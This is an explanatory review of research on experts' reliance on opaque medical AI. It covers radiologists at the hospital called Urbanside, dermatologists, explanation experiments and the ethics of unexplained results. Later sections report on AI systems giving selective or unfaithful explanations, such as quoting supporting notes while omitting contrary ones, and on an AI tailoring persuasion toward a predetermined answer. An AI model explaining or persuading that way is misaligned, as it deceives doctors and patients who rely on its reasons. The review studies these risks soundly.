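Lebovitz and colleagues began fieldwork in January 2019 at a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. Over ten months they spent more than 500 hours observing radiologists form diagnoses, and took notes on over 1,000 cases. They studied 40 radiologists in three departments and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists were also training students and junior doctors, so they often explained their reasoning aloud. Each department had its own AI tool. All three used neural networks, had good published results and gave no explanations. In each department the radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the tool's result.

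The chest radiologists were looking for nodules, small growths in the lung that may be cancerous. A CT scan shows the chest as a series of thin slices, with hundreds of small white circles that may be normal tissue or bone. The radiologists scrolled through neighbouring slices to tell nodules from blood vessels, since a vessel continues from one slice to the next and a nodule stops abruptly. They were often unsure even after several passes, and worried about nodules hidden behind a rib. They then clicked an icon to show the tool's results as circles on the scan.

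In most of the cases the researchers observed, the tool and the radiologist disagreed. Sometimes the tool had not marked a nodule the radiologist had found, but more often it had marked places the radiologist had not. The radiologists could not tell why the tool had marked one white spot rather than another, and this made them less certain.

The radiologists re-examined each place the tool had marked. They zoomed in, scrolled back and forth through the surrounding tissue, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One radiologist, puzzled by three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another quickly recognised two marks as normal bone. Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation practices" for anything experts do to relate the tool's output to their own knowledge. The radiologists often revised their first view, and they felt more confident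 at the end even when they overruled the tool. One called the tool "mission-critical". When it failed to load for another radiologist, she messaged and then phoned the technician, worked on a different case while she waited, and went through the scan several more times before reluctantly writing her report without it.

The breast radiologists went through the same first steps. Each typically assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging under three minutes per case. They searched the mammograms for abnormal areas, but found it harder to judge whether those areas were likely to be malignant, since cancer can closely resemble healthy tissue. Their tool marked suspicious places with a star, a triangle or a plus sign, depending on the type of abnormality. Its marks differed from their assessments in the large majority of cases, usually because it marked additional areas. One radiologist could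 see no difference between the calcium deposits it had marked and those it had not.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. They had often already noticed the area and judged it harmless, for example because it had looked the same for years. They also disregarded the tool when it failed to mark something that worried them, and one said she could not call off a biopsy on that basis. A few thought the tool helpful in very dense breast tissue, where small calcium deposits are hard to see, but most considered it one more step in an overloaded day.

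In the children's department, the radiologists estimated bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to treat a child who is growing slowly. They compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age, picked the closest match and worked out whether the bone age was within the normal range. They found this fairly straightforward. Their tool, introduced in 2018, filled in the report with a bone age and whether it was normal or abnormal. Its estimate roughly matched the radiologist's in about a third of cases.

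When the tool's estimate did not match their own, radiologists who had been fairly sure of their answer began to doubt both themselves and the tool. They wondered whether its estimate was based on the wrist or the fingers, and could not understand how it arrived at an age such as 11 years and 8 months, because they worked in whole years. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9 years, then saw that the tool's estimate was close to 10. She looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, found nothing new and kept her estimate. The radiologists rarely changed their answers to take account of the tool's.

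| | Chest | Breast | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt before seeing the tool's result | High | High | Low |
| Main evidence to re-examine | CT slices with adjustable contrast | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray and a textbook |
| Tool's output | Circle on a suspected nodule | Symbol on a suspicious area | Age in years and months |
| Disagreement with the tool | Most cases | Large majority | About two-thirds |
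| Usual response | Re-examine, often revise | Glance and dismiss | Look again, keep first view |

Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' approach "engaged augmentation" and that of the breast and bone-age departments "unengaged". They define unengaged use as ignoring the tool's results or accepting them without reflection, and argue that it is close to automation. That description fits blind acceptance, but nearly all the unengaged use they observed was rejection. Radiologists who ignore the tool decide alone, and it only adds the time they spend looking at its result.

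### Why the departments responded differently

Since all three tools were opaque, opacity alone cannot explain why two departments rejected the tools' results. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three other factors: how far the tool could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. They found no clear difference between the departments' general attitudes to AI.

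The tools' results also differed in how easy they were to check. A circle on a CT scan means the tool has detected a nodule there, and a radiologist can check for one without knowing why the tool drew the circle. A mark on a mammogram also gives a location, but looking there again may not settle whether the tissue is malignant. An estimated bone age gives no location. The developers' method could map the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to each estimate, but Urbanside had not installed that feature, so the bone-age tool was opaque partly because of how the hospital had set it up.

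Time pressure was most severe in the breast department. With 100 patients a day, one extra minute for each would add an hour and forty minutes of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often a mark reveals something the radiologist has missed. If 5 in every 1,000 women screened had cancer, and the tool marked all five along with 300 healthy women, a radiologist would see about 30 marked cases a day but only one woman with cancer every two days. The radiologist would often have found her tumour without the tool. It might then be reasonable to only glance at most marks, although an explanation would help if it let the radiologist dismiss the harmless ones faster.

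The bone-age radiologists may have had little to gain from investigating disagreements with their tool. In published tests, it had agreed with specialists on whether a child was normal or abnormal in over 95% of cases, though they could still have disagreed often about the exact age. If the radiologist estimates a nine-year-old's bone age at eight and the tool estimates nearly ten, both estimates may be within the normal range and lead to the same diagnosis.

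These explanations are plausible, but a comparison of three departments cannot separate them. The chest radiologists had more images to consult, results that were easier to check and a tool that helped with the task they found hardest. They also had a higher opinion of the tool, which could be why they checked its results, but checking could also have raised their opinion, since it occasionally revealed a nodule they had missed. To isolate one factor, a hospital could switch on the map for a random half of bone-age cases, or give breast radiologists more time on randomly chosen days.

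The study also did not establish which department made better decisions. The chest radiologists' extra confidence may have been misplaced, and some of the nodules they added may have been harmless. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore their tool, or may have missed cancers by doing so. In one case, a breast radiologist called a woman back for more images because of an area the tool had not marked. A week later, a colleague judged the area benign. That suggests the tool was right and could have spared her a second visit, but nobody can be sure without long-term results. Lebovitz and colleagues also describe how often radiologists revised their judgements with words such as "regularly" rather than counts, so no one can calculate a rate of reliance for each department.

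The frequent disagreement at Urbanside may not be typical of newer software. In the 2026 field study of pulmonary embolism software, radiologists' final diagnoses agreed with most of the software's positive results. Lebovitz and colleagues, however, compared the tools with radiologists' first judgements. If a tool contradicts its users less often, they will have more time to investigate each disagreement.

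The radiologists at Urbanside seem to have minded not knowing the chest tool's reasons only when it disagreed with them. When it agreed that a scan contained no nodules, they felt relieved and moved on, although they knew no more about its reasons. But if a rib has hidden a nodule from both the radiologist and the tool, their agreement is very weak evidence that the scan is clear.

### What dermatologists want to know

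Interviews with dermatologists suggest that doctors can be interested in AI without expecting a reason for every result. Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists about using AI to diagnose melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Twelve were very keen, three were interested but had serious concerns, and two expected little benefit. These interviews provide only weak evidence that doctors resist AI.

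The dermatologists did want explanations, but mostly of how a system was built and tested. Many accepted that it might be impossible to trace how it had reached a particular result, because it processes so much data. They wanted scientific proof that it was valid, and information about how it worked, who had helped to design it and whether its developers used confirmed diagnoses to improve it. Hospitals and vendors can disclose most of this even when the model is too complex to explain.

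One participant said that if an AI identified a melanoma where she saw a harmless mole or a less dangerous tumour, she would cut it out to be safe. An unexplained warning can be enough to act on when acting does little harm and wrongly ignoring it could be fatal. The breast radiologist who would not cancel a biopsy just because the AI had flagged nothing was using the same logic. But in breast screening, where the tool produced many false alarms, acting on every warning would have meant a great many unnecessary tests.

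None of the 17 dermatologists had used AI in clinical work, so they were describing what they expected to do. Eleven of them worked at a private clinic where the interviewer was operational director, and may have wanted to seem open to new technology. Doctors' predictions of their own behaviour are also unreliable. The dermatologists tested by Küper and colleagues knew how accurate their AI was, the sort of information these interviewees wanted, but still rarely let it correct them.

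### Resistance among patients and consumers

The best-known experiments on resistance to medical AI tested potential patients rather than doctors. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that consumers were less willing to use health care provided by an AI than by a human, and would pay less for it. They were also less sensitive to differences in performance when the provider was an AI.

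Longoni and colleagues attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will take less account of a patient's individual characteristics and circumstances than a person would. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted more strongly. The researchers also found that resistance disappeared when they described the care as personalised, when it was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. In the last case the doctor still decides, as in the hospital studies above, so these experiments give little reason to think that patients would object to a doctor who consults an AI. One of the dermatologists could hardly imagine a patient accepting a diagnosis from an AI system alone, but Göndöcs and Dörfler note that the dermatologists were making assumptions about their patients and had not asked them.

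*Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), the same team's reply to a critical commentary, stressed that their claim was about resistance when all else is equal. A patient may dislike the idea of an automated diagnosis and still choose it if it is more accurate or cheaper.

In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) traced people's reluctance to use medical AI partly to its opacity. In preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants, they found that people were reluctant both because they felt they did not understand how algorithms make medical decisions and because they overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions. For example, a patient may think it obvious how a dermatologist recognises a melanoma, but be unable to say which features of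 a mole matter or how the doctor weighs them. Patients therefore overestimate how much more transparent a doctor is than an algorithm.

Doctors may have a similar illusion about their colleagues, but these experiments did not test that. Doctors know more than patients about how other doctors reason. They can also question a colleague. The answer may leave out knowledge the colleague cannot put into words, but it gives them something to check.

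### Whether a doctor should act on an unexplained result

Ethicists have argued over whether doctors may use opaque AI at all. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus, nor any trend towards one. The central argument against acting on an unexplained result can be set out as follows:

1. A doctor should be able to justify a decision by reasons that apply to the particular patient.
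2. An opaque system gives the doctor a recommendation without any such reasons.
3. The system's record of accuracy is not a sufficient reason by itself.
4. Therefore, a doctor who follows the system against their own judgement cannot justify the decision, and should not do so.

The first premise draws on the idea that doctors must answer to their patients. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, add that doctors who set aside their own conclusion without knowing what is wrong with it may sacrifice their integrity. They borrow this point from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that making people act against their convictions alienates them from their actions. The premise is persuasive but cannot be absolute, because medicine already tolerates some decisions that doctors cannot fully explain. Lim and colleagues note that experienced doctors often rely on intuitions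 they cannot put into words.

The second premise is true of the recommendation itself, but the doctor may find reasons elsewhere. The chest radiologists never learned why their tool had marked a spot, but by the time they changed a report, they had looked at the spot again and had their own reasons. The premise therefore applies mainly to recommendations that are hard to check, such as a bone age or a proposed treatment. Lim and colleagues also warn that a doctor may invent the missing explanation, deceiving both doctor and patient. This can also happen when a doctor takes a second look expecting to find what the AI found.

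The third premise is the most disputed. Suppose that a doctor is right in 80% of cases on a yes-or-no question and an AI in 90%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 260 times, and a doctor who never follows the AI will be wrong in 180 of these (69%). Lim and colleagues present this as a dilemma in which the doctor must either accept a worse expected result for the patient or act on a conclusion they do not understand. They also point out that researchers can test a system's reliability without understanding how it works, by comparing its recommendations with existing data.

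The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy should come before explanation. As Blackman and Veerapen report his view, opaque decisions are common in medicine, since doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, as long as trials have shown that they do. Paracetamol, metformin (a diabetes drug) and many antidepressants are standard examples. On this view, if doctors can responsibly prescribe these drugs, they can also responsibly follow an AI that has passed equally rigorous tests.

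Blackman and Veerapen report two main objections. The first is that a doctor who prescribes lithium for a mood disorder does not know how it works, but does know the reasons for choosing it for this patient. If the patient's age or ethnicity was very rare among trial participants, the doctor can take that into account. With an opaque AI, the doctor does not know which factors influenced the recommendation or by how much. The second is that a drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, but an AI can perform much worse in another hospital, even one in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many images impossible to grade.

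Both objections weaken the comparison with drugs, but neither shows that doctors need a reason for each result. A doctor needs information about how the tool was built to find out whether its training data included patients like this one, and a hospital needs to test the tool on site to find out whether it works in the lighting there. An explanation for each scan would be a poor substitute for either. The objections do show that London's condition is demanding, because someone has to show that a system works where doctors will use it. The hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model without an independent check had not met that condition, so they could not have defended the model by comparing it to paracetamol.

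A stronger reason for wanting explanations is that doctors have to combine the recommendation with what they already know. In the earlier example of the shadow on a scan, a doctor who treats patients above a 50% probability of disease should treat this one if the AI's warning came from a blood test, but not if it came largely from the same shadow. The doctor cannot work out which it was from the AI's overall accuracy. A list of the AI's inputs is sometimes enough, but if the doctor and the AI read the same image, the doctor also needs to know which features influenced the result.

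To show how reasons can help, Lim and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prefers one treatment when an AI recommends another. The doctor learns that the AI's recommendation depended partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it and discovers a genetic risk they had overlooked. An opaque system would have given the same advice, but the doctor would have had to follow it blindly and would have learned nothing for the next patient. The doctor might instead have found that the link to ethnicity was a mistake and rejected the advice. Lim and colleagues conclude that transparency is a reason to prefer one system over another but not a requirement, and that hospitals may have to weigh it against accuracy. Their argument depends on doctors being able to use explanations well, and experiments on this have had mixed results.

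Blackman and Veerapen also object to the argument as a whole, because many authors assume that using an unexplained result means letting the machine decide or relying on that result alone. A doctor who considers the result alongside an examination, a history and other tests still has reasons for the final decision. Blackman and Veerapen therefore accept the argument only against opaque systems that act autonomously. Their objection works when the other evidence supports the recommendation. When the doctor's own evidence contradicts it, the only reason to follow the AI is its record, and the third premise becomes decisive again.

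### Disagreement and second opinions

Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel (2022) proposed that when an AI's diagnosis contradicts a doctor's first diagnosis, the doctor should have to get a second opinion from another doctor. They argued that doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility for the decision with each other, but not with an AI. The patient also gets an answer that a person can explain.

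Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, test this rule on an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. A well-tested AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather monitor the patient without treatment. Waiting for a colleague could do harm, because treatment for a clot works only if it begins promptly. The colleague might also recommend a third option, which would add to the disagreement. The rule also relies on the second doctor not sharing the limits and biases of the first.

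Whether a second opinion helps can depend on that assumption. In the example with 260 disagreements, the first doctor would be right in 180 by always following the AI. Suppose a second doctor, also right 80% of the time, judges these cases without considering the AI's answer. If the two doctors' errors are independent, the second opinion will be right in 208 cases, 28 more than the AI. But doctors with similar training may find the same cases difficult. If the second doctor repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the second opinion will be right in only about 160 cases, and following the AI would have been better for the patients.

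The rule could also take a lot of time. At Urbanside, the breast tool's results differed from the radiologists' judgements in the large majority of cases, so each radiologist would have needed more than 50 second opinions a day. A hospital could apply the rule only when a disagreement would change the patient's treatment and there is enough time to get a second opinion. Many of the bone-age disagreements would probably not have met those conditions.

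Pozzi and colleagues also reject the rules that a doctor should always defer to the AI or always overrule it. They think a disagreement can be useful if it makes the doctor reconsider, and both sides may be partly right. In their case, the AI's recommendation is based on results from many similar patients, while the doctor has seen that this patient is stable and has heard about the patient's bad experiences with blood thinners. The doctor might settle on a short course of treatment, which neither had proposed at first. But a short course could expose the patient to bleeding without doing enough about the clot, so the doctor needs evidence for that option too.

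## Whether explanations improve experts' decisions

Doctors may be entitled to reasons, but reasons do not necessarily lead to better decisions. To improve an expert's judgement of a system's recommendations, an explanation has to help the expert accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. An explanation that merely makes recommendations more convincing will increase acceptance of both. For a yes-or-no question:

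accuracy = *a* × share of right recommendations accepted + (1 − *a*) × share of wrong recommendations rejected

A rise in accuracy does not by itself show that an explanation helped an expert judge recommendations. Suppose an explanation makes an expert accept 10 percentage points more of all recommendations, right or wrong, without making the expert any better at spotting errors. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the expert gains 7.5 points from right recommendations and loses 2.5 from wrong ones, so accuracy rises by 5 points. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls by 2 points.

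### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations in these studies are local, which means they explain one recommendation rather than the whole model. For an image, software can produce a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the result, such as part of a lung on a chest X-ray. For a patient's record, it can list feature weights, which show how much each item contributed. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a system that proposes an insulin dose and shows these weights. Other systems show similar past cases. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite a quiz experiment in which players saw the training examples that influenced the system's answer.

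An AI's stated confidence, such as "87% sure", can help an expert decide which recommendations to check, although it gives no reason for them. The scores have to be calibrated, meaning that about 87% of the answers given with 87% confidence are right. Bansal and colleagues found that their model's scores were poorly calibrated and had to correct them.

Large language models can give reasons in ordinary prose. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 radiologists in which GPT-4 gave advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

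### Heat maps and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps would reveal that a model was faulty. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part in the online study. Each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, using their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. They assessed two patients without help, six with an AI's ratings and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI's ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

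Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | AI's rating alone | Rating with heat map |
|---|---|---|
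| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who recognised the bias could have ignored the model and kept their accuracy near 73%. The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost, which was not a significant improvement. The biased ratings did harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have.

The researchers had expected the heat maps to reveal the bias, because the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of low bone density in patients over 80. The heat map showed only the location, so to recognise the fault a clinician had to notice that the model was responding to bone, realise that thin bones are a sign of age, and conclude that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. Ribs lie over the lungs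 in a chest X-ray, so some clinicians may have thought a coloured patch referred to the lung behind the bone. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

These clinicians were not radiologists. They were also answering an online survey, so they may have spent less time on the heat maps than they would with real patients. But specialists may gain little from heat maps either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, and the last increase was not significant.

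### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

When an AI is more accurate alone than with a person, anything that makes people accept its recommendations more often will improve their accuracy, even if they cannot tell when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues looked at eight of the many earlier studies that had seemed to show that explanations help, and found that the AI was more accurate alone than with a person in every study that reported the figures. In one, people trying to recognise fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

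The team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to decide whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For logic questions, it was a short written argument.

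Unassisted participants were right on 82% of the beer reviews, and the AI on 84%. Participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, a case of complementarity. Those who also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words, reached 88%, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer increased accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it by roughly as much overall when the AI was wrong.

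On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they saw these obvious mistakes and began to rely on the AI less.

The team also tried showing arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made participants agree with the AI less often in those cases, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. A reader who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. Replacing the AI's own highlights with passages a researcher had selected did not significantly improve accuracy either, though participants liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the selected passages found the AI's help useful, compared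 with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. All these participants were lay people doing short tasks, so the effects may differ in size for experts.

### A transparent algorithm that staff overruled

Seeing how a system works can also make experts more willing to overrule it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a fashion company, which Brown identifies in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade. The company's staff decided how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, they had recommendations from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they used a machine-learning model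 they could not interpret, which drew on 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

The staff accepted more recommendations from the opaque model when they felt very uncertain about the decision, and they performed better with it. When the two models were about equally good, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions, and concluded that "overconfident troubleshooting" was part of the cause. When the simple algorithm's recommendation surprised them, staff made up a story about how it had calculated the number, then used that story to reject the recommendation. Suppose a shop sold 10 handbags in each of two weeks and 20 in the third, and the algorithm recommends sending 14. An employee may decide that a street festival caused the jump and send only 10. The festival explanation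 could be valuable private information or a guess that happens to fit. Employees had less material for such stories when the model was opaque.

The staff also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, which reassured them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the effect of opacity itself, because the two algorithms also differed in their data and in who had worked on them. For a cleaner test, the company could have given all staff the opaque model's recommendations and shown an explanation to a random half.

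In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical reason why an AI's opacity might persuade even a perfectly rational expert. An AI may disagree with a doctor because it detected something the doctor overlooked, or because it gives a different weight to something they both saw. The doctor should usually give way in the first case but often not in the second. When the AI gives no reasons, the doctor cannot tell which case applies.

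Explanations can improve a doctor's decisions even when they make the doctor follow an AI's recommendations less often. Suppose a doctor thinks that certain patients are healthy, but an AI recommends treating them. For half of them, the AI has detected a shadow that the doctor missed, and 70% of these patients are ill. For the other half, both have detected the shadow but the AI gives it more weight, and 40% are ill. A doctor who knows the AI's reasons will treat only the first group and be right 65% of the time. Without the reasons, the doctor knows only that 55% of all these patients are ill, so will treat everyone and be right 55% of the time.

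Li and colleagues show that opacity can nevertheless improve accuracy when doctors worry about their reputation. If skilled doctors often overrule the AI, less skilled ones may do the same to look skilled. Opacity makes skilled doctors more willing to follow the AI, so others can follow it without embarrassment. When doctors disagree with an opaque AI, they cannot settle the disagreement by reading its reasons, so they may also look again or order another test. At Urbanside, chest radiologists looked again at unexplained marks, which fits this prediction, though Lebovitz and colleagues did not test it.

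Experts may benefit more from understanding a system's results than from understanding how it works. IESE Business School describes a study of pricing software at the fashion company Zara, where managers often overrode the recommended prices. When Zara gave them clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, the managers who had overridden the software most began to follow it more.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

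Explanations have helped in some experiments. Mishra and colleagues cite one by Schemmer and others in which people who saw feature weights accepted more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that physicians who did not specialize in reading X-rays benefited from correct advice that came with an explanation.

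In all these cases, the explanation probably made the answer easier to check than to work out. Finding a path through a maze takes a long search, but anyone can trace a path that is already drawn to see whether it reaches the exit. A physician may struggle to find a small fracture on an X-ray but recognise it when an arrow points to it. A reader can notice that two sentences conflict without knowing which is true. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2024) likewise argue that explanations are most useful when they help people verify an answer.

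This condition also helps explain the failures. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study needed only about 17 seconds to judge a beer review, so highlighted words could save them little time. To check the argument for an answer to a logic question, they had to redo much of the logic. In Jabbour's study, even a clinician who understood the heat map still had to diagnose the patient.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, the 2018 study of numerical estimates, found that people who could see how a model had reached its answer were less likely to notice large errors. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people paying attention to the model's reasoning instead of the case.

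Explanations can do little to help experts catch errors of omission, because software that reports a clear scan has no finding to point to. An explanation that is easy to check can also be selective. A language model may quote a sentence from a patient's notes that supports its diagnosis and leave out another that contradicts it. The doctor can quickly confirm that the quoted sentence is there, but will find the omitted one only by reading the notes.

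### Prompts to decide or reflect first

Designers can also make accepting a recommendation harder, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that, for example, made people decide before seeing the AI's answer or wait for it to appear. These designs reduced over-reliance but required more effort, and people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most. An employer who chooses software by user satisfaction might therefore reject the most effective designs.

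Such prompts also take time, and even 30 seconds per patient would be a heavy burden at the pace of Urbanside's breast department. A hospital could limit them to cases where the AI's confidence is low.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may also increase under-reliance, if people become attached to their answer. This could be one reason the dermatologists tested by Küper and colleagues accepted so little correct advice. Making people think for longer gives them no new evidence, so a prompt to do so is most likely to help an expert who could find the error by looking again.

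### Advice split by data source

Mishra and colleagues used their car-price experiment to test a newer kind of explanation. An AI that combines photographs with technical data usually gives a single verdict, which hides any conflict between the two. The researchers asked the language model GPT-5.1 to judge each car separately from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, and others also saw the two separate ones. Half of each group also received written reasons. The combined verdict was right on 75% of the cars, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

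| What participants saw | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Combined verdict with reasons | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts with reasons | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Participants with the most information made the most correct decisions, but they also rejected the fewest wrong recommendations. They did better because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same increase in agreement would have lowered their accuracy.

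Seeing the separate verdicts made almost no difference to what participants did when the verdicts conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, participants accepted 80% of right recommendations, up from 71%, but rejected only 25% of wrong ones, down from 37.5%. They seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, but both verdicts came from the same model, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the combined verdict was right. Treating agreement as confirmation in this way resembles the correlation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists.

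Written reasons did somewhat better. They significantly increased the share of correct decisions, by about 3 percentage points, with no clear fall in the rejection of wrong recommendations. But they did not have a detectably different effect on acceptance of right and wrong advice, so this is not evidence that they helped people tell the two apart. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability. This would help only if conflicts predicted errors, which they did not in this experiment but might in a real system.

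### Systems that answer objections

A language model can answer questions about its recommendation. A doctor can ask whether it considered the patient's kidney function, for example, and may save time if the answer points to a test result in the record. But the model can also answer each objection with another persuasive argument. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites research in which conversations led to more appropriate reliance than fixed explanations did, and other research in which conversations led to over-reliance when the AI was wrong.

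Their own experiment shows how much the framing of an argument can influence people. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical shares as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half of the participants, it adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their values and circumstances, but used the same evidence. Of these participants, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were roughly twice as high.

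These participants knew that the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct or trustworthy than the others did. The choice had no right answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than accuracy. The participants were also lay people, and exploratory results suggest that those with less investment expertise were easier to sway. Doctors would presumably be easier to sway on unfamiliar diseases, which are also the ones they are more likely to ask for advice about.

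### Whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its result

An explanation can make sense to the reader (be plausible) without reflecting how the system produced its result (being faithful). In the logic experiment, for example, a researcher condensed some of the written arguments from a preparation book and made up others to support the remaining answers, including wrong ones. The arguments had nothing to do with how the model had chosen its answer, but participants still did worse when they read a good argument for a wrong answer.

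Software-generated explanations can be unfaithful too. Many of the highlighted words in the review experiments came from LIME, a method that makes small changes to a text, such as removing words, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. The highlights describe the simpler model, which may be a poor approximation of the original. Mishra and colleagues cite research showing that different explanation methods often explain the same result in conflicting ways, so an expert's view of why a system made a recommendation may depend on which method the developers chose.

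The reasons a language model writes are also generated text, and they may not match the process that produced its answer. According to research cited by Mishra and colleagues, models that take both images and text often answer from language patterns and make little use of the image. Such a model might recommend treatment because of a phrase in the patient's notes but give a shadow on the scan as its reason.

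Whether an explanation needs to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, depends on how the doctor uses it. If the explanation mentions a shadow and the doctor finds it on the scan, the shadow is a good reason for treatment even if it played no part in the model's answer. But the doctor needs a faithful explanation to check whether the model has counted the same shadow twice or is biased. A written explanation from the biased pneumonia model could have mentioned a cough and a fever without mentioning age. The heat maps at least highlighted bone, but the clinicians did not recognise this as a sign of bias.

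Developers can find such a bias more easily than a doctor who sees one case at a time. If a system reads patients' records, developers can change a recorded age from 82 to 62, leave everything else unchanged, and see how much the estimated risk of pneumonia falls. If it reads only X-rays, they can compare how often it wrongly reports pneumonia in patients over and under 80. Neither test relies on the system's explanation. Jabbour also recommends checking a model for biased behaviour before clinicians use it.

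## How perceived usefulness leads to use and to new working routines

People can like an AI's help even when it doesn't improve their decisions, as Bansal and colleagues found when they showed selected passages to readers of beer reviews. What experts think of a tool still matters outside the laboratory, because many of them can choose not to use it. Perceived usefulness is the best-studied predictor of whether they use it.

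### The technology acceptance model

Fred Davis, an American researcher on information systems, published the technology acceptance model in 1989. He defined perceived usefulness as the degree to which a person believes that a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use as the degree to which they believe that using it would take no effort. He measured each belief with six statements, such as that the system would let the person work more quickly, which people rated from unlikely to likely. In its simplest form the model has one main path and one side path:

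ease of use → usefulness → intention to use → use

ease of use → intention to use

The main path starts with ease of use because effort spent operating a program leaves less for the work. A doctor who has to open three screens to find a risk score may think the score is accurate but not useful to her.

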